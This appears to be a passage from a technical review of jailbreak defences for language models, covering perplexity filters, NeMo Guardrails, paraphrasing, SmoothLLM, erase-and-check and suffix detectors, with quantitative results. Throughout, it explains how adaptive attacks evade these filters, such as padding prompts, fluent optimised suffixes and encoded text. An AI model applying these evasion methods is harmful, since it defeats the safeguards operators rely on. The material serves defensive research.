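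The filter also still works against GCG on newer target models. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that a perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate on Llama-3 from 42% to 0%. The success rate of COLD-Attack, which searches for fluent text, fell only from 35% to 26%.

### Attacks that look normal to a filter

Wang and colleagues conclude that perplexity filters work only against GCG and similar attacks with unreadable suffixes. The filters' failures on TAP and handwritten jailbreaks support this, as does a test on documents that a model looks up to answer questions. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) planted fluent adversarial passages among normal ones and measured how often an adversarial passage had a higher perplexity than a normal one. A useless filter would score 0.5 and a perfect one 1.

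On two collections of general questions, the filter scored 0.548 and 0.760. On financial questions it scored only 0.197, because the adversarial passages were usually more predictable than the legitimate ones. Their average perplexity was 11.4, compared with 20.1 for the legitimate passages. Lowering the threshold would have blocked legitimate passages before adversarial ones.

Some text that people can't read also gets through the filter. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) encoded each of about 20,000 English prompts in five ways, including base64, reversed text and binary. They scored the results with three small models, and perplexity alone did not clearly separate the encoded prompts from the originals. One likely reason is that some codes are repetitive. In a long string of ones and zeros, for example, only a few tokens are plausible at each step.

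Counting the average number of characters per token worked much better than measuring perplexity, with an accuracy above 99%. A tokeniser has long tokens for common words but builds encoded text from short pieces, so one passage took 128 tokens in English and 294 in a simple cipher. This check also takes less compute because it needs no scoring model. But it may not help with adversarial suffixes, which can contain whole words in a meaningless order.

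### A filter that developers can install

NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, includes two optional perplexity checks. Both use a larger version of GPT-2. Their documentation, *Jailbreak Protection*, gives their default thresholds and test results.

One check measures the perplexity of the beginning and end of a prompt, where attackers usually put optimised tokens, and flags the prompt if either exceeds 1,845.65. NVIDIA reports that it caught 49 of 50 GCG prompts and flagged 0.04% of prompts that weren't jailbreaks. But the threshold is the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 prompts, so the check was guaranteed to catch 49 of them, and the result doesn't show how many new GCG prompts it would catch. The false positive rate is more informative, although it also comes from a particular set of English prompts.

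This check applies only to text of more than 20 words. This limit avoids the false alarms that Alon and Kamfonas found on very short prompts, but it leaves short prompts unchecked.

The other check divides the prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high results, so it tends to flag long, fluent prompts, such as elaborate role-plays. A gibberish suffix makes a prompt less likely to be flagged. If the suffix doubles the perplexity and adds little length, the score falls by almost half. At the default threshold, this check caught 31.19% of a mixed set of jailbreaks and flagged 7.44% of other prompts, many of which resembled the instructions that developers write for chatbots.

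The checks can also slow a service down. In NVIDIA's tests on prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, they took an average of about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds on a GPU and 2 to 3 seconds on a CPU. If the software can't reach the detector, it lets the prompt through and returns no error to the caller. A developer who isn't monitoring the detector could lose the protection without noticing.

Other companies also distribute the toolkit. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* explains how to use it with models on the company's OpenShift AI platform. This makes the perplexity checks easy to obtain, but it doesn't show how many services have switched them on.

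### Ordinary prompts that score high

Alon and Kamfonas found that ordinary prompts with high perplexity included programming code, mathematical expressions, misspelt English, irregular symbols and words from other languages. Shi and colleagues add web addresses to this list, and suggest that no single threshold or window size may suit every topic.

A single typing error can trigger a perplexity filter. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, the extra letter in "This film is goodd" was enough to push the sentence past a threshold of 1,000. In a long prompt, the other words would dilute the error and the whole-prompt average would barely change. The same averaging also hides adversarial suffixes, so a developer who shortens the filter's window to catch them will also flag more misspelt words.

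Web addresses and code can trigger the filter more easily than a single typing error because they may fill a whole window. The random-looking part of a link to a shared document has no pattern for the model to predict. A reasonable request, such as asking a chatbot to explain a pasted error message full of file names and memory addresses, may contain windows that score as high as a GCG suffix.

Filters that use GPT-2 have particular trouble with less common languages because GPT-2 was trained mainly on English. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a study of using perplexity to detect machine-written text, found that replacing a more broadly trained model with GPT-2 made the detector worse, most of all on multilingual text. The study attributes this to weaker and less stable probability estimates for languages other than English. NVIDIA says its checks are only for English and will produce significantly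 more false alarms on other languages and on code.

Tokenisation adds to the difficulty. Zychlinski and Kainan show that GPT-2 uses six tokens for a three-character Chinese phrase meaning "How are you?". At that rate, a ten-token window would cover about five characters, and the model would be predicting fragments of characters rather than words. A threshold chosen for English sentences has no clear meaning for such text. A multilingual scoring model should reduce the problem, but the developer would still need to measure false alarms separately for each language.

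An average false positive rate doesn't show these differences. If a filter flags 9% of all prompts, someone who writes plain English may never notice it, while a programmer or a speaker of a less common language may set it off many times a day.

### How many flags are right?

Even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones, because most prompts are harmless. If b is the share of prompts that are attacks, d is the share of attacks that the filter catches and f is the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is:

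d · b / (d · b + f · (1 − b))

Jain and colleagues' windowed filter has an average false positive rate of 8.87%. If 1 prompt in 10,000 were an attack and the filter caught every one, it would also flag about 887 ordinary prompts for each attack.

The table compares this with two of the other filters, assuming that their test results would hold for real traffic.

| Filter | Attacks caught | Harmless text flagged | Flags that are right |
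|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-token windows, 2023 average | 100% | 8.87% | 1 in 890 |
| Email filter for Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.75% | 1% | 1 in 150 |
| NeMo Guardrails, start and end of prompt | 98% | 0.04% | 1 in 5 |

The false positive rate affects how reliable a flag is much more than the detection rate does. The email filter misses almost a third of attacks, yet its flags are about six times as reliable as the 2023 filter's. The assumed frequency of attacks matters just as much as the false positive rate. If only 1 prompt in a million were an attack, about 1 in 410 flags from the NeMo Guardrails check would be right.

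At 10 million prompts a day, a false positive rate of 8.87% means 887,000 false alarms, while a rate of 0.04% means 4,000. A service that refused every flagged prompt might find only the lower rate acceptable. At the higher rate, if false alarms fell randomly across prompts, a person who sent 20 prompts a day would have an 84% chance each day of being wrongly refused at least once.

### Further checks instead of refusal

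A false alarm does much less harm if it leads to another check rather than a refusal. Jain and colleagues suggest using perplexity this way, for instance by having another model paraphrase a flagged prompt before the chatbot answers it. Someone who pasted in an unusual but harmless question would still get a reply, though perhaps a slightly worse one.

Suppose a second check stops 90% of the attacks it receives and wrongly refuses 1% of the ordinary prompts. Out of 10,000 prompts, the windowed filter would send it one attack and 887 ordinary prompts, and the second check would refuse about nine of the ordinary ones. Wrongful refusals would fall from 8.87% of ordinary prompts to 0.09%, and about 1 refusal in 11 would be of an attack. A developer could use a slower, more expensive second check, because it would run on only about 9% of the traffic. These figures assume the second check is as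 accurate on code and unusual languages as on other text, which the developer would have to test.

The second check only receives prompts that the filter has flagged, so it can't catch attacks that the filter missed. A developer who adds one can therefore lower the filter's threshold, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer attacks. Alon and Kamfonas say the right balance depends on the cost of each kind of error, on how much code, mathematics and multilingual text users send, and on what other defences the model has.

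Jain and colleagues also suggest that a company could use flags to find malicious users. A token search that runs directly on a chatbot may send thousands of strange prompts from one account, and most of them will fail. A filter could reveal the search before it succeeded, even if each flag was weak evidence by itself. An attacker who found a string on another model would need to send only one prompt, so there would be no such pattern. A programmer who pasted in error messages all day might collect nearly as many flags as an attacker, so someone would still have to look at the prompts before closing the account.

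## Can an attack be made to pass the filter?

On open models, an attacker who plans for a perplexity filter can usually get past it, though this sometimes lowers the attack's success rate or takes more computation. This looked difficult in 2023, because search methods then rarely found suffixes that were both predictable and effective. Later methods do find them, and some of the text they produce is as meaningless to a person as a GCG suffix.

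### The first attempt

GCG's loss ignores perplexity, so a filter that catches ordinary GCG suffixes may still fail against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Jain and colleagues tried such an attack on their own filters. They made the search minimise a weighted sum of two losses, one for the agreeing reply and one for perplexity:

loss = (1 − w) · L_reply + w · L_perplexity

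Raising the weight w soon made the attack less successful than the plain harmful request with no suffix. At the highest weight before that happened, almost all the attacks passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At that weight, the attacks worked about as often as the plain requests.

Shorter suffixes gave the filter less to detect. The table shows average results at that same weight.

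| Suffix length | Attack success | Passed the ten-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |

If working and passing the filter were independent, a ten-token suffix would do both about 17% of the time. An attacker would have done better with the plain requests alone, which worked roughly a third of the time on these weakly defended models and, by design, never triggered the filter.

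Jain and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of searching through text. They would have expected an optimiser working on images to satisfy both goals quickly. They also limited their conclusion to "currently available optimizers", and later results justified that caution.

### Hiding a suffix in the average

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* avoided the usual arguments about what counts as harmful by using a clear rule, that the model must never write the word "purple". The researchers trained three open models until they obeyed the rule on every ordinary test question, including questions about grapes and mixing paint. GCG suffixes then made the models break it almost every time. Adding a whole-prompt perplexity filter restored perfect protection because it caught all the suffixes.

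The researchers then adapted the attack by adding predictable prose to the prompt, which lowered its average perplexity. Almost all the adapted prompts had lower perplexity than any of the natural questions. The defence now worked on 24.2% of the test questions for Llama-2, 6.7% for Vicuna and none for another model.

Their conclusion that no classifier based on perplexity or length could stop this attack is too strong. The suffix was still gibberish, so a windowed filter might have caught it, and the NeMo Guardrails check for long, fluent prompts might have flagged the padding.

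In *GhostPrompt*, Zeng, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in a model that reads both images and text. Padding with repeated text raised an attack's success rate under a perplexity filter from 13% to 46%.

### Making the suffix fluent

Padding leaves the suffix itself unchanged. Other attacks make all of the added text predictable.

Two unrelated methods from 2023 are called AutoDAN. The one by Liu and colleagues starts with handwritten jailbreaks, then repeatedly recombines and rewords them. The one by Zhu and colleagues writes a suffix from left to right, looking for tokens that help the attack and are also likely.

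Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT*, built on GCG. Their search can insert and delete tokens as well as swap them, and it penalises high perplexity. They also changed what it aims for. Models such as Llama-2 often began by agreeing and then refused, so Thompson and Sklar trained a copy of the target model to answer harmful requests and searched for prompts that made the original behave like the copy. They compared their results on Llama-2 with published ones:

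| Method | Success rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 56% | Over 100,000 |
| AutoDAN (Zhu and colleagues) | 31% | 769 |
| AdvPrompter | 23% | 87 |
| COLD-Attack | 67% | 27 |
| FLRT | 96% | 33 |

The comparison is rough because the papers used different criteria for success, and the earlier ones measured the perplexity of the added text alone, while Thompson and Sklar measured that of the user's whole message. Still, a method that succeeds 96% of the time at a perplexity of 33 has overcome the conflict that Jain and colleagues ran into. Each attack on a single request and model cost less than $1.

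These searches use the target's internal workings. *GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024) needs only the target's replies. Basani and Zhang trained a language model to write suffixes, then improved it using scores of the target's replies. Their attack succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-4o and 59% of those to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but these rates depend heavily on the judge. On Llama-2, with ten tries per request, the success rate was 64% according to their own judge and 31% according to StrongREJECT, an existing judge.

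In a survey of 52 people, 79% rated GASP's prompts as the easiest to understand among those from four attacks, including GCG. This is only indirect evidence about filters, because none of the five defences that Basani and Zhang attacked was a perplexity filter.

### Logit-Gap Steering

One of the clearest tests of a filter against fluent suffixes comes from Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*. Before a model computes the probability of each possible next token, it gives each one a score called a logit. Li and Liu look at the first token of the reply and compare the highest logit among tokens that begin a refusal with the highest among tokens that begin an agreement:

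gap = ℓ_refusal − ℓ_agreement

If the gap is g, the refusing token is e^g times as likely as the agreeing one. On a small Llama model, the median gap for harmful requests was 0.8 before the model's chat and safety training, which made the refusing token about twice as likely, and 12.7 afterwards, which made it about 330,000 times as likely. To succeed, a suffix has to bring the gap down to zero or below.

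Li and Liu searched only among tokens that were plausible at each position under the model's probabilities. This left 30 to 99 candidates out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Many of the resulting suffixes read like a chatbot politely offering to help. Their median perplexity was 23, compared with 29,885 for GCG suffixes. A few that Li and Liu found without a fluency constraint scored much higher, in one case 3,086.

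The tests used 13 open models and 520 harmful requests, with GCG suffixes and strings of random characters for comparison. Every prompt also included a short agreeing phrase. Each method had eight suffixes per family of models, and an attack counted as a success if any of the eight worked. The perplexity filter scored the whole prompt. In a separate test, a safety classifier called Llama Guard 3 checked the model's reply instead.

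| Suffixes | No defence | Perplexity filter at 1,000 | Classifier on the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-Gap Steering | 76.9% | 76.0% | 17.5% |
| GCG | 64.7% | 1.0% | 8.5% |
| Random characters | 54.4% | 52.7% | 6.1% |

The filter stopped nearly all the GCG attacks and almost none of the new ones. It also missed the random characters, which are just as meaningless as GCG's suffixes but had an average perplexity of 871, slightly below the threshold. The high success rate of random characters suggests that the agreeing phrase caused much of the attacks' success, so the new suffixes' lead of about 23 percentage points over random characters better measures what they added.

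Keeping the scoring model secret would not have helped much. The new suffixes did about equally well against filters that used any of four scoring models, including GPT-2, which the search did not use. Li and Liu suggest that a filter could do better by scoring only the suffix, with a stricter threshold. The operator of a real service doesn't know where a suffix begins, so the filter would have to score the prompt in windows. At a threshold of 1,000, a windowed filter would probably still miss most text with a perplexity of 23, except perhaps where two phrases join awkwardly.

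The classifier did better because it looks for harmful content in the reply, however the user obtained it. It blocked between 52% and 56% of replies for each of the three kinds of suffix.

These results apply mainly to open models. The search needs the logit of every token. When Li and Liu limited it to the top 20 logits, as some commercial interfaces do, it made the same first choice as it did with all the logits at most 18% of the time. Suffixes from open models worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 for 5.4% of requests, compared with 4.0% for an agreeing phrase alone. This difference could be due to chance.

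### Attacks on a sliding window

*LatentBreak* tested attacks against a filter with a sliding ten-token window and a threshold set to flag 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts.

Their own attack replaces words in the harmful request with near-synonyms instead of adding a suffix. It keeps a replacement if it moves the model's activations closer to those for harmless requests. Another language model checks that the request still means the same thing. The final prompt is usually only slightly longer than the original and easy to read.

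The table shows results on Vicuna 13B. The template attack combines a long handwritten prompt with tokens found by random search, and AutoDAN here is the method by Liu and colleagues.

| Attack | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| GCG | 89.9% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 89.3% | 0% |
| Template attack | 84.9% | 3.1% |
| PAIR | 66.0% | 18.9% |
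| TAP | 70.0% | 14.5% |
| LatentBreak | 74.8% | 66.7% |

AutoDAN's prompts have a low average perplexity because most of the text is a fluent template, but a sliding window detects any odd passage. The filter also stopped most of the otherwise successful PAIR and TAP attacks, even though both methods write in ordinary language. With the filter in place, asking Vicuna plainly worked better than either method.

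This is surprising because the filter that Shi and colleagues used on emails missed every TAP attack. PAIR and TAP prompts are long, which gives the filter more windows to check, but length alone can't explain the difference. A prompt six times as long as a typical harmless one, with similar text, would set off this filter only about 3% of the time, so the prompts must also have contained unusual passages. Another likely reason is that a filter for emails needs a higher threshold than one for tidy instructions, because emails are full of names and web addresses. A perplexity filter may therefore stop some readable attacks on a service whose normal traffic is very uniform.

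The filter only slightly reduced LatentBreak's success rate on other models too, from 75.5% to 71.1% on Mistral 7B and from 10.7% to 8.2% on Llama-2. The low rates on Llama-2 show that swapping a few synonyms often isn't enough against a model with strong refusal training. The template attack's success rate on Llama-2 fell from 57.9% to zero with the filter.

### One fluency budget for every attack

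The template attack failed here because nobody had adapted it to the filter. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* examines what happens when someone adapts an attack this way. A threat model defines what an attacker may do, and this one limits how unusual any part of a prompt may be.

Instead of a language model's perplexity, the researchers used a simpler measure that is the same for every target. They counted how often each token follows each other token in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. An N-gram is a sequence of N tokens, and they used pairs, so N is 2. The probability of token b after token a is:

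P(b | a) = count(a, b) / count(a)

If "kettle" occurred 2 million times and "is" followed it 100,000 times, the probability of "is" after "kettle" would be 1 in 20. The researchers add one to the count of each pair, so that a pair missing from the text has a very low probability rather than zero.

The filter measures perplexity over a sliding window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs of adjacent tokens. No window's perplexity may exceed 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text meets. The limit is much more generous than it may seem. Suppose an ordinary pair has a probability of 1 in 200, and a pair that never occurs in the trillion tokens has a probability of 1 in 2 million.

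| Unseen pairs, out of seven | Perplexity | Within the budget? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | Yes |
| 1 | 750 | Yes |
| 3 | 10,400 | Yes |
| 4 | 38,600 | No |

The researchers adapted five attacks to this budget, mostly by discarding candidate text that exceeded it. They tested the attacks on ten open models with 300 harmful requests, and gave every model the same safety instructions. One attack, BEAST, extends a prompt with tokens to which the target model assigns high probability.

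| Attack | Average success, no budget | Average success, adapted to the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Template attack | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

The budget stopped practically all the template and GCG attacks that had not been adapted to it. The adapted versions lost only a few percentage points and still did better than the attacks designed to be fluent. Part of the template attack's success comes from a handwritten prompt, so GCG's 24% better shows what a token search can do alone.

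On Llama-2, the original template attack relied heavily on pairs that never occur in the trillion tokens, while the adapted version used mostly common ones. On Llama-3.1, even the original attack used more natural pairs. The researchers suggest that Meta may have trained the newer model to resist gibberish.

### What evading the filter costs

The same researchers also adapted the template attack to filters that use a language model's perplexity, including a windowed filter like Jain and colleagues'. They compared the effort needed to attack Llama-2 on 50 requests.

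| Filter | Success rate | Median computation, compared with no filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1 |
| N-gram | 62% | 1.5 times |
| Windowed, using Llama-2 | 62% | 6.8 times |

The prompts that passed the windowed filter also passed a whole-prompt filter. This reverses the result from 2023, but part of the attackers' improvement came from a more lenient threshold. Jain and colleagues' windowed filter flagged almost 9% of ordinary instructions, while the later one flagged 0.1%.

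The filter's strictness greatly affects how often attacks succeed. Tightening the N-gram budget until it rejected 5% of ordinary text made it hard for the template attack to succeed more than 25% of the time on Llama-2, but many services couldn't accept that many false alarms. Even the lenient budget rejected 69% of requests translated into Finnish.

Researchers disagree about whether making an attack require more computation counts as protection. Jain and colleagues argue that it does, since real attackers have limited resources and GCG already requires a lot of computation. The N-gram researchers argue that it creates a false sense of security, because a test with a fixed limit on computation may stop before the attack succeeds. The calculations here support the second view. On a processor that performed 10^14 operations per second, the median attack would take about 6 minutes without a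 filter and 39 minutes with the windowed filter. The delay would inconvenience someone who needed a new prompt for every request, but it would hardly matter to someone who wanted one prompt to share.

Evading a filter doesn't always take more computation. Li and Liu found eight suffixes for a family of models in about two minutes on one GPU, using less than a hundredth of the computation of a single standard GCG search. They considered only plausible tokens, which made the suffixes harder to filter and the search much smaller.

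### Dividing the work between a filter and readable tests

A filter could be useful even if attackers can evade it, as long as any text that passes is similar to something a red teamer might write. The filter would stop the gibberish, and people and fluent models would look for failures in everything else.

A perplexity filter removes most possible gibberish. If a string of n tokens has a perplexity of at most T, the scoring model gives it a probability of at least 1 in T^n. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most T^n strings can pass. With a threshold of 1,000 and 20 tokens, that is at most 10^60 of roughly 3 × 10^89 possible strings.

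A huge number of strings can still pass the filter. Suppose that at each step, at least 50 tokens have a probability above 1 in 1,000. A string made only of such tokens always passes, and there are at least 50^20, or about 10^34, such strings of 20 tokens. Testers don't need to try them all, because a model that resists one role-play will often resist a similar one. But this only helps if the fluent strings that attackers find are similar to the prompts that testers write.

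A person could have written some of these attacks, such as LatentBreak's reworded requests and most of Li and Liu's offers of help, but finding the right words is harder. When Li and Liu picked their method's top-ranked token, the gap shrank by between 2.1 and 4.8 logits, depending on the model. When they picked at random from the same plausible tokens, it shrank by 1.0 on Llama but grew by 1.4 on Gemma and 0.9 on Qwen. Fluent text chosen without feedback may therefore make a refusal more likely. A red team that gets feedback from the model, as GPT-Red does, has a much better chance of finding this kind of attack than one working through a fixed list.

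### Predictable nonsense

Other strings pass the filter without resembling anything a tester would write. When Thompson and Sklar first penalised perplexity, their search found prompts that had low perplexity under Llama-2 but looked like nonsense to the researchers. One had a perplexity of only 17.6. Some scored low because they repeated the same few tokens, like the row of exclamation marks that GCG starts from. Long prompts that started from random tokens developed fairly fluent patches of English, French and Japanese but made no sense as a whole.

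Nonsense can also pass the N-gram budget, because it checks only neighbouring pairs of words. Every pair in "the end of the first time to the other side of" is common, but the phrase as a whole makes no sense.

Thompson and Sklar made their prompts more natural by averaging the perplexity over several models and penalising repetition. They then searched for one prompt that would work on many requests. This prompt had an average perplexity of about 118 and succeeded on 88% to 90% of new requests to three open models. It is mostly English words in a grammatical-sounding order, but it rambles at length without making a point. Thompson and Sklar were unsure what the long passage before the request was for, but removing everything before the request cut the success rate on Llama-2 from 90% to 43%.

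A prompt like this has too low a perplexity to be caught by a filter with a threshold of 1,000, and a human tester would have no reason to write it. OpenAI's rule that GPT-Red's jailbreaks must resemble plausible conversations would probably exclude it too. A threshold low enough to catch nonsense with a perplexity of 17.6 would also flag a great deal of ordinary writing.

Thompson and Sklar's two corrections suggest a better filter. They found that a search is much less likely to produce nonsense that scores as predictable under two or three models than under just one. A developer could therefore score each prompt with several models and check separately for repetition. This would take more computation, and an attacker could adapt to it too, but the text that passed should be closer to what people write, and so to what readable red teaming covers. The developer would have to run a token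 search against the model and the filter together to find out how much predictable nonsense still gets through.

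## Which defences alter or inspect the input?

Most defences that rewrite or inspect a prompt stop nearly all ordinary GCG suffixes but fail against fluent attacks or attackers who adapt to the defence. Erase-and-check holds up better because it guarantees protection against short additions to a harmful request. Checking what an AI agent is about to do also holds up better, because the check works the same way whatever the input looked like.

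### Paraphrasing

A suffix from a token search usually depends on its exact tokens, so a developer can defend against it by having a second model reword every prompt before it reaches the chatbot. The rewording should preserve the meaning of an ordinary request, but the second model usually drops a string that has no meaning to preserve.

Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase prompts that contained GCG suffixes, then gave the paraphrases to three small open models. The table shows how often the models complied.

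| Model | Request with suffix | After paraphrasing | Request without suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It could do little for Alpaca, which complied with almost every harmful request even without the suffix. Alpaca's small improvement came about because ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request.

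The models also gave worse answers to ordinary instructions. Scores fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information.

Shi and colleagues found no such loss when Gemini 1.5 summarised paraphrased emails. They still expect one on long or complicated prompts, which their emails may not have represented. They also note that paraphrasing always adds a delay, because the main model can't start until the paraphrase is ready. A classifier can run alongside the main model, and the service can discard the reply if the classifier finds an attack.

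Paraphrasing was much less effective against readable attacks. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, it cut the success rate of Beam Search, which adds random tokens to an instruction, from 99.4% to 0.8%. The success rate of TAP, which uses prompts in ordinary language, fell only from 87.8% to 36.4%. Readable attacks can survive paraphrasing because rewording an instruction preserves its meaning. If a garbled suffix has a hidden meaning, a good paraphraser might even restore it, as the translator in *Deciphering the Chaos* may have done.

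An attacker can also target the paraphraser. Jain and colleagues used GCG to find a string that Llama-2 paraphrased into a ten-token adversarial string of their choice. They needed the paraphraser's weights, and expect the attack to be much harder without them.

### Splitting the text differently

Retokenising changes how software divides the text into tokens without changing the text itself. For example, a tokeniser that normally treats "studying" as one token might split it into "study" and "ing". The model then no longer receives the token sequence that the attacker optimised.

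Jain and colleagues made the tokeniser skip a random 40% of the steps in which it joins short pieces of text into longer ones. GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but rose from 70% to 78% on Falcon. The change also made replies to ordinary instructions worse and split text into more tokens, which took up more of the space available for the prompt.

Retokenising also weakened Vicuna's refusals. Even without an adversarial suffix, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues suggest that models learn to refuse requests split into tokens in the usual way and are less reliable when the split is unusual. They think training on randomly split text might fix this.

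One adaptive attack against retokenising used only single characters separated by spaces, which leaves a tokeniser little to split. On Vicuna and Guanaco, it did no better against this defence than the original attack.

Google's tests of spotlighting, a related defence, were less encouraging. Spotlighting inserts a special token into untrusted text every eight characters and tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. Shi and colleagues found that it works mainly by breaking up the attack's tokens. In one scenario on Gemini 2.0, Beam Search injections developed without spotlighting succeeded against it 13% of the time, while those developed with it in place succeeded 65% of the time.

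### Voting among altered copies

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, proposed making several copies of each prompt, randomly changing some characters in each, and running the model on all of them. A judge program decides whether each reply is a jailbreak. If more than half are, SmoothLLM returns one of the jailbroken replies. Otherwise, it returns one of the others.

Suppose there are ten copies, and the changes to each copy break the attack with probability 0.8, independently of the rest. The attack wins the vote only if it survives in at least six copies:

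P = Σ C(10, k) · 0.2ᵏ · 0.8¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 10

This comes to about 0.6%, compared with 20% for a single altered copy.

It is plausible that an altered copy of a GCG prompt has a 0.8 probability of breaking the attack. The average attack prompt in Robey and colleagues' tests on Llama-2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If the attack fails whenever at least eight suffix characters change, each copy has a nearly 0.8 chance of breaking it.

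The calculation assumes that the copies are independent. SmoothLLM chooses the changes to each copy separately, but 0.8 must also be the right probability for the particular prompt. If 0.8 is an average over many attacks, copies of the same prompt will tend to survive or fail together. In the extreme case, four attacks in five break under any change and the fifth survives every change, so 20% of attacks succeed however many copies there are.

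An attacker can make this problem worse by searching for prompts that survive in more than half of their copies, because voting then helps the attacker. A prompt with a 60% chance of surviving in each copy wins a ten-copy vote 63% of the time.

SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of ordinary GCG suffixes from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama-2 to below 1% on both when it used eight or more copies of the prompt and changed enough characters. With only two copies, each with 10% of its characters changed, the rate fell to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama-2. But SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of PAIR, a readable attack, on Vicuna and GPT-4.

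Robey and colleagues also tried to adapt GCG to the defence. They couldn't compute gradients through SmoothLLM, so they optimised suffixes against a simplified version and tested them on the real one. These suffixes did no better than ordinary GCG suffixes. This is only weak evidence of protection, because a search that used the defended model's replies, or aimed for fluent text, might have done better.

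Running ten copies of a prompt takes about ten times as much computation as running one. The random character changes also make ordinary prompts harder to answer. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama-2's score on a test of physical common sense fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) criticises this trade-off and proposes replacing the random changes with rewrites that preserve the prompt's meaning, which combines voting with something close to paraphrasing.

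### Erase-and-check

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Aounon Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) started with a small classifier that flags harmful requests. It recognised all 120 harmful requests in a test set, but when they ran GCG against it, 12 added tokens were enough to make it miss every one.

Erase-and-check runs a classifier on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a set limit, such as 20. If the classifier flags any of these versions, the defence flags the prompt.

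If the classifier recognises a bare harmful request, erase-and-check is guaranteed to catch the same request with any suffix up to the length limit. One of the shortened versions it checks is the bare request itself, and the suffix can't affect the classifier's decision on that version. The guarantee therefore holds for both fluent and gibberish suffixes, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

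A developer can find out how well the defence works under attack by testing the classifier on bare requests alone. The small classifier's 100% is a minimum for erase-and-check on the same requests under attack. With Llama-2 as the classifier, Kumar and colleagues got a minimum of 92%. This narrows the protection gap without a search for adversarial suffixes.

The method takes much more computation if the added tokens might not be at the end of the prompt. The table shows how many versions of a prompt the classifier would have to check.

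| Position of the added tokens | Most tokens added | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere in a 30-token prompt | 20 | 411 |
| Scattered anywhere in a 30-token prompt | 3 | 4,526 |
| Scattered anywhere in a 30-token prompt | 6 | 768,212 |

The figure of 4,526 counts the whole prompt and every version of it with one, two or three tokens deleted (1 + 30 + 435 + 4,060). On one GPU, with the small classifier, Kumar and colleagues measured an average of 0.3 seconds per prompt for a block of up to 20 tokens and 28 seconds for up to six scattered tokens. They knew of no attack that scattered its tokens this way.

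A faster version checks only a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It caught more than 90% of GCG attacks in under 0.03 seconds, but it offers no guarantee because it may skip the shortened prompt that would be flagged as harmful.

Deleting words can make a harmless prompt look harmful. For example, the programming question "How do I kill a child process?" becomes "How do I kill a child" when its last two tokens are erased. Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem by training the small classifier on fragments of safe prompts. When checking for suffixes of up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check wrongly flagged about 2% of safe prompts with this classifier and 3% with Llama-2. They generated the safe prompts with ChatGPT, so the rates could be higher on real users' prompts.

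The guarantee doesn't cover harmful requests that the classifier misses even in their plain form, or suffixes longer than the limit. It also doesn't cover attacks that reword the request, such as a role-play or LatentBreak's synonyms, because no deletion turns these back into the plain request. Many prompt injections aren't covered either, because a classifier trained on harmful requests wouldn't be expected to flag an instruction to forward an email.

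### Detectors trained on attacks

A detector can look for the suffix instead of the harmful request. In *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) reasoned that if a language model can learn to write adversarial suffixes, the suffixes must have patterns that another model can learn to recognise. Their filter splits a prompt into sentence-like segments and uses a small classifier to label each one as ordinary text or part of a suffix. It deletes the segments labelled as suffix, so the chatbot receives the plain harmful request, which it should refuse.

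They trained the classifier on ordinary instructions combined with suffixes from a collection of about 419,000 from GCG and the two AmpleGCG projects. On new examples from the same sources, its F1 score, which unlike F2 weights precision and recall equally, was 98.4%. They then ran attacks with four combinations of model and suffix generator, using 20 suffixes per harmful request.

| Model and source of suffixes | Attack success without the filter | With the filter |
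|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, AmpleGCG | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama-2, AmpleGCG-Plus | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5, AmpleGCG | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4, AmpleGCG-Plus | 18.4% | 3.9% |

The filter completely removed 76.4% of suffixes overall. The paper's abstract reports an attack success rate below 4% with the filter, but the rate for GPT-3.5 was much higher. In one failure, the filter deleted most of a suffix but left two ordinary English words, which were enough to make GPT-3.5 comply. Khachaturov and Mullins attribute this to the model's weak refusal training.

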